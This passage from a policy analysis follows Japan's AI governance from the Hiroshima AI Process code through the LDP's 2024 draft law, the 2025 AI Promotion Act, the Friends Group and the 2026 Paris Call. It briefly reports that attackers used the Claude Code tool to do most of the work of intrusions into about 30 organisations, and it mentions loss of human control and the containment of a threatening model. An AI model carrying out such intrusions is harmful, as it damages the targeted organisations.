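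On this evidence, the framework is useful for learning how participating companies manage risk, but it is a weak check on them and does nothing about developers that refuse to take part. Whether that is enough depends largely on how dangerous the most advanced systems are. A company's poor answers about a customer-service chatbot may do little harm, but some of the risks in Action 1 could kill many people, and for those it is hard to justify letting each company assess itself.

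### The party's draft law and the AI Promotion Act

Some LDP members had reached a similar conclusion by February 2024, when a working group linked to Taira's AI project team drafted a "basic law" on responsible AI. Under the draft, the government would designate the developers of the most powerful models. The law would require them to test high-risk systems, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, tell users when content came from AI, and report to the government on their compliance. The draft also included penalties.

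These duties overlap heavily with Actions 1, 4, 6 and 7 of the code. The working group was in effect proposing to make parts of the Hiroshima code compulsory in Japan for a few large companies, less than four months after the G7 agreed to it as a voluntary text.

In its white paper that April, Taira's team was more cautious. It supported only the minimum hard law necessary for the most serious risks and wanted to leave everything else to guidelines. This fitted its aim of making Japan the world's most AI-friendly country better than a broad statute would have. The party therefore disagreed more about how far binding rules should go than about whether to have them.

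Parliament passed a much lighter law in May 2025. Under the AI Promotion Act, businesses are supposed to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and advise the companies involved. It contains no special duties for developers of the most powerful models, although such duties were the main point of the 2024 draft.

Article 13 links the act to the Hiroshima process by directing the government to prepare guidelines in line with international norms. Ema and colleagues read this article and related provisions as making businesses responsible for transparency and accountability. They also write that the government plans to align its guidelines with the Hiroshima framework. A Japanese company that reports to the OECD can therefore use the same work to show that it follows the guidelines at home. But a company that neither reports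 nor follows the guidelines faces no penalty under the act.

The government has since reopened the question with the review that Kihara ordered in October 2026. The review aims to establish "trustworthy AI", according to the Prime Minister's Office, but Kihara did not say whether it should lead to binding duties. He wants an interim report by the end of the year, mainly on how to spread AI through the economy and public services. He left "strengthening AI governance" until after the new year, so the government does not seem to consider it the most urgent part.

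A few weeks later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for much stricter rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants laws that require the leading AI companies to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices. Under his proposal, governments could also block risky training, but he opposes a general pause in AI development.

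Outside testing is already part of Action 1, and Anthropic has reported under the voluntary framework twice. Under Amodei's proposal, the company could not refuse the tests, and a bad result could have legal consequences. Amodei has a business interest in such a law, since it would also bind competitors that currently spend less on safety. That does not make his argument wrong. The absence of Meta and xAI from the Hiroshima framework shows the same weakness in voluntary rules, which do not bind companies that stay out.

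Japan could write such duties into a revised AI Act, as the 2024 working group wanted. But it would have difficulty enforcing them alone, because most of the companies concerned are American and train and test their models outside Japan.

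## The Friends Group and Hirai's view of Japan's part in making AI rules

Japan can do little by itself to hold American developers to its rules, so it has tried to persuade other governments to support the Hiroshima texts, mainly through the Friends Group, launched in May 2024. The communications ministry's *Supporters* page defines the group as "a voluntary framework of countries supporting the spirit of the Hiroshima AI Process".

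Countries that join the Friends Group commit only to supporting the spirit of the Hiroshima AI Process. They do not have to pass a law, make their companies report to the OECD or change their existing AI rules. Because the group is so easy to join, its size is a weak measure of how much its members have done.

### Who has joined

| Date | Countries and regions | Partner organisations |
|---|---|---|
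| May 2024 | 49 | – |
| February 2025 | 55 | 16 |
| October 2025 | 58 | 26 |
| March 2026 | 66 | 38 |

In its *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025), the communications ministry listed all 58 members the group then had. The EU and its 27 member states made up 28 of them. They already had the AI Act, so joining probably changed little for them. Switzerland was the only one of the OECD's 38 members that had not joined, and it sent a minister to the group's next meeting.

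Only 15 members were outside both the EU and the OECD. They included India, Kenya, Nigeria, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates and eight countries in Southeast Asia. None of them was represented in the G7 when it wrote the code, so they are better evidence of Japan's reach than the European members. China and Russia were not members.

The partner organisations in the table belong to the Partners' Community, which Japan launched in February 2025 to help member governments apply the Hiroshima texts and to get more companies to report. Half of the 16 founders were Japanese, including NEC, NTT, SoftBank and the government's aid agency. The others included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the World Bank, and Anthropic joined later that year. Meta and xAI were not on the October 2025 list and have not reported to the OECD either.

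Some partners want more than voluntary rules. In a June 2025 statement to the G7, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American non-profit, welcomed the process as "critical progress" but urged the G7 to turn the principles into enforceable law. CAIDP reproduces the statement on its page *Hiroshima AI Process*.

### The Tokyo meetings and the Action Plan

The group first met in person in Tokyo on 27 and 28 February 2025. According to the communications ministry's *Results of the Friends Group Meeting*, members presented their AI policies and discussed what they expected from global governance. Taira, by then digital minister, sent a closing video message.

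The second meeting, on 15 and 16 March 2026, was also in Tokyo, with the OECD and the World Bank as co-hosts. The ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group* reports 190 participants. Thirty-four of the 66 members took part, and Brazil came as an observer. Nine countries, including Malaysia, Indonesia, Cambodia, Norway and Peru, sent someone of ministerial rank. Japan was the only G7 member among the nine. It seems to have had more success interesting Southeast Asian governments than keeping the attention of the other G7 governments, which wrote the code with it.

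The meeting produced the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Action Plan 2026, a list of things that members and partners offered to do over the following year. All of it is voluntary. Three of the more concrete offers were:

- Singapore's media and technology regulator would work with Japan's communications ministry to compare the Hiroshima code with Southeast Asia's regional guide to AI governance.
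- Thailand's foreign ministry would hold a workshop with the OECD, Britain and Japan, where Southeast Asian officials could test a prototype of the OECD's toolkit for AI policy.
- The World Bank and the communications ministry would run "AI Academy" courses in Japan for officials and others from member countries, on skills, infrastructure and AI in local languages.

The Singaporean project is the most relevant to international rules. A company that already follows the regional guide could use the comparison to see which parts of the code it does not yet meet. The World Bank courses are closer to development aid, but they may still increase Japan's influence, since countries with little AI industry have more use for training than for a code aimed at developers of the most advanced systems.

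Much of the rest of the plan has little substance. Anthropic's entry describes its Transparency Hub, its economic index and its reports to the OECD, all of which it was producing anyway. The software company Autodesk listed its past achievements. CAIDP offered to build a web page about the process and has done so. Only four governments (Japan, Singapore, Thailand and Egypt) lead any item in the plan, so belonging to the group seems to involve little work for most of its 66 members.

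### Hirai on AI and cyberattacks

Hirai's personal view of Japan's role is harder to establish than his party's. His remarks at the first meeting of his new headquarters, on 13 October 2026, are his own words, but they were about cyberattacks.

The LDP published its account of the meeting two days later, and Akinai reported its contents. Hirai opened by saying that attackers had very probably used AI in recent cyberattacks. He added that people who use AI routinely and people who do not will differ in their feel for it and their sense of danger. It is unclear from Akinai's report which group he thought was more worried. He may have been warning colleagues who rarely use AI that they could underestimate the threat.

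Jack Clark of Anthropic then described attack methods and how AI was likely to develop, using real examples that the party did not identify. Anthropic had published several such examples. In the best known, from September 2025, attackers used its Claude Code tool to try to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, and concluded with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-backed group was responsible.

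Neither of Hirai's remarks concerns the Hiroshima AI Process, and both are too brief to show what he thinks of it. The meeting suggests that Japan could also gain influence by dealing directly with AI developers. In October 2025, Anthropic signed a cooperation agreement with Japan's AI Safety Institute on methods for evaluating AI.

Two months later, in an urgent proposal of December 2025, the LDP's AI and web3 subcommittee and digital headquarters set a more ambitious goal. They wanted the world's AI developers to commission the institute to test their most advanced models before release. This would give Japan some of the benefits of a law on outside testing, without the problem of enforcing it abroad. But a developer could decline, and the institute would need to be good enough at testing for companies to want its help.

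### Taira's argument for including China

Taira made a broader argument at a conference near Tokyo on 12 June 2026. He named four risks that no country can manage alone: cyberattacks, biological weapons, AI systems that develop themselves further, and the loss of human control. The organiser's summary, Boston Global Forum's *From Hiroshima to the AI Age* (2026), paraphrases most of the speech.

According to the summary, Taira thought that if only Western countries tightened their rules while others went ahead without limits, innovation and risk would fall out of balance. He wanted international governance modelled on how the world learned to manage nuclear weapons, and he thought China had to be part of it. He presented the Hiroshima AI Process as one way Japan hoped to contribute.

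The process differs greatly from what he described. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty binds the countries that join it, and international inspectors check that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons. The Hiroshima code is not binding and has no inspectors. China is outside the G7 and was not in the Friends Group in October 2025.

China could also be reluctant to adopt a code it had no part in writing, especially one that treats threats to "democratic values" as a risk. Taira's four risks are easier to agree on. His new list leaves out human rights and interference in democracy, which were among the main concerns in the party's 2023 white paper, and undemocratic governments can also fear a biological attack or an AI system that nobody can control.

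Trust is the obvious difficulty in reaching an agreement with China. The agreement would have to prevent cyber campaigns like the one Anthropic described, which Anthropic blamed on a group working for the Chinese state. That makes an agreement more valuable, but other countries would also want a way to check compliance, which would be much harder to negotiate than another set of principles.

Hirai and Taira agree that AI-enabled cyberattacks are a serious danger. In October, Hirai discussed how alert people in Japan are to this danger but not its international side, so his remarks neither support nor contradict Taira's view on China.

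### "Designing trust" in White Paper 2.0

Three weeks before Taira's speech, a subcommittee under Hirai's headquarters had set out the party's position in the LDP's White Paper 2.0. The subcommittee thought the argument over stricter or looser regulation had become too narrow, and wanted Japan to turn to the "design of trust". By this it meant combining rules, technical controls such as testing and auditing, and a public that understands AI well enough to use it safely.

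The subcommittee still supported regulation, though the phrase could suggest otherwise. It asked the government to consider penalties for companies that refuse requests for information under the AI Act, and to keep studying whether operators of especially important AI should have to report on their safety arrangements. It also wanted parliament to stop waiting for a serious accident before starting work on a law.

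The subcommittee took the same approach abroad. It wanted Japan to develop the Hiroshima AI Process "with an eye to the AGI era", when AI can match people at most kinds of mental work. The communications ministry would lead talks among governments on when to audit very powerful models and how to contain one that became a threat. The subcommittee thought joint work on risk assessment and auditing would make the process more effective.

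This goes well beyond the 2023 code, which gives governments no role in auditing or containing a model. But the subcommittee proposed neither a treaty nor an inspectorate, and it left the talks to the ministry that already runs the Friends Group. It wrote of "like-minded partners" and "friendly countries", and its chapter on international cooperation does not mention China. Taira therefore went further than his party's paper on which countries should take part in the talks.

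### The case that Japan leads

Takaichi told the Friends Group in March 2026 that Japan "has taken the lead in international discussions", citing the first international norms for generative AI. The claim to be first depends on the word "generative", because the OECD had adopted principles for AI in general in 2019. Takeshi Iwaya, then foreign minister, had described Japan's leadership more as an ambition. According to Cabinet Office minutes from September 2025, he thought it important that Japan should lead international cooperation because it had been early to set out norms through the Hiroshima AI Process.

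The best evidence for the claim is that Italy, Canada and France each continued the process in turn after Japan's year as chair. In June 2025 the G7 leaders also said they would use its results to build trust in AI. Many G7 initiatives fade after the chair changes, so this is an achievement, though Italy and the OECD deserve a good share of the credit.

Japan's position between Europe and the United States probably helped. Matsuo, the chair of the AI Strategy Council, told the Government of Japan in a 2024 article that the country was in the "middle ground" between those who promote AI and those who lean towards regulation. A country closer to either side might have found it harder to broker a text. According to the article, the principles and code were worded somewhat abstractly so that people with different views could agree on them. Much of the criticism is about this vague wording.

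The number of reports from Japanese companies is weaker evidence. Seven of the 17 organisations that CAIDP lists in the first batch of April 2025 were Japanese. This shows that the government can persuade its own companies to take part, but not that it can influence foreign ones.

### The G7 meeting of October 2026

The case against the claim has become stronger since autumn 2026, as the G7 has started to discuss other arrangements for the most capable models, often called frontier AI. Its digital ministers met online on 20 October. According to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (Akinai, 2026), the chair issued a statement on AI security that included a specialist high-level group as one option.

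The group is only an option in a chair's statement, and it could build on the Hiroshima code. But its inclusion suggests that at least some G7 governments think the existing process is not enough for frontier AI. White Paper 2.0 had called for Japan's communications ministry to lead this kind of discussion. If the G7 creates the group, Japan's influence will depend on whether it helps write the group's mandate.

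### The Paris Call

Three weeks later, France hosted a meeting on AI security. Jiji Press (2026) reported in *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* that Takaichi joined online on 9 November. She said international cooperation was essential and named cyberattacks and loss of control as new dangers, both also on Taira's list.

The meeting produced a declaration called the Paris Call. Its signatories commit to creating a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with oversight by those authorities and evaluation by independent outsiders. Its terms are firmer than those of the Hiroshima code, under which companies mostly judge themselves. It is still a political declaration,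 and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks it lacks effective enforcement, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* that Takaichi did not sign the declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) confirms that Japan had not signed that day, listing the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The phrase "international rules" in Ziegler's headline makes the declaration sound more binding than it is. It was also still open to new signatures, so Japan could join later.

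Takaichi's reason for not signing is unclear. One possible reason is that Japan's AI Act lacks the kind of safety standards for frontier developers that the declaration assumes, and the government had only just begun to review the act. Japan may also have wanted to align with the United States, which did not sign either, or officials may have needed more time.

Not signing the text weakens Japan's claim to lead on international AI rules, though less than it would have if the rest of the G7 had signed. Britain, Germany and Italy did not sign either, and Canada and France were the only G7 governments that did. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed, as did Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that had spoken at one of the LDP's hearings.

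The declaration also names the Hiroshima process first among the efforts that "laid the groundwork" for cooperation, and five of the six governments that signed belong to the Friends Group. So Japan's earlier work influenced the new text, or at least its drafters thought the work deserved credit, although France organised the next step.

Japan's main plan for regaining the initiative is to host an AI summit. Takaichi told the Paris meeting that she wanted to do so soon, and White Paper 2.0 targets the fiscal year that starts in April 2028, when the Hiroshima code will be more than four years old.
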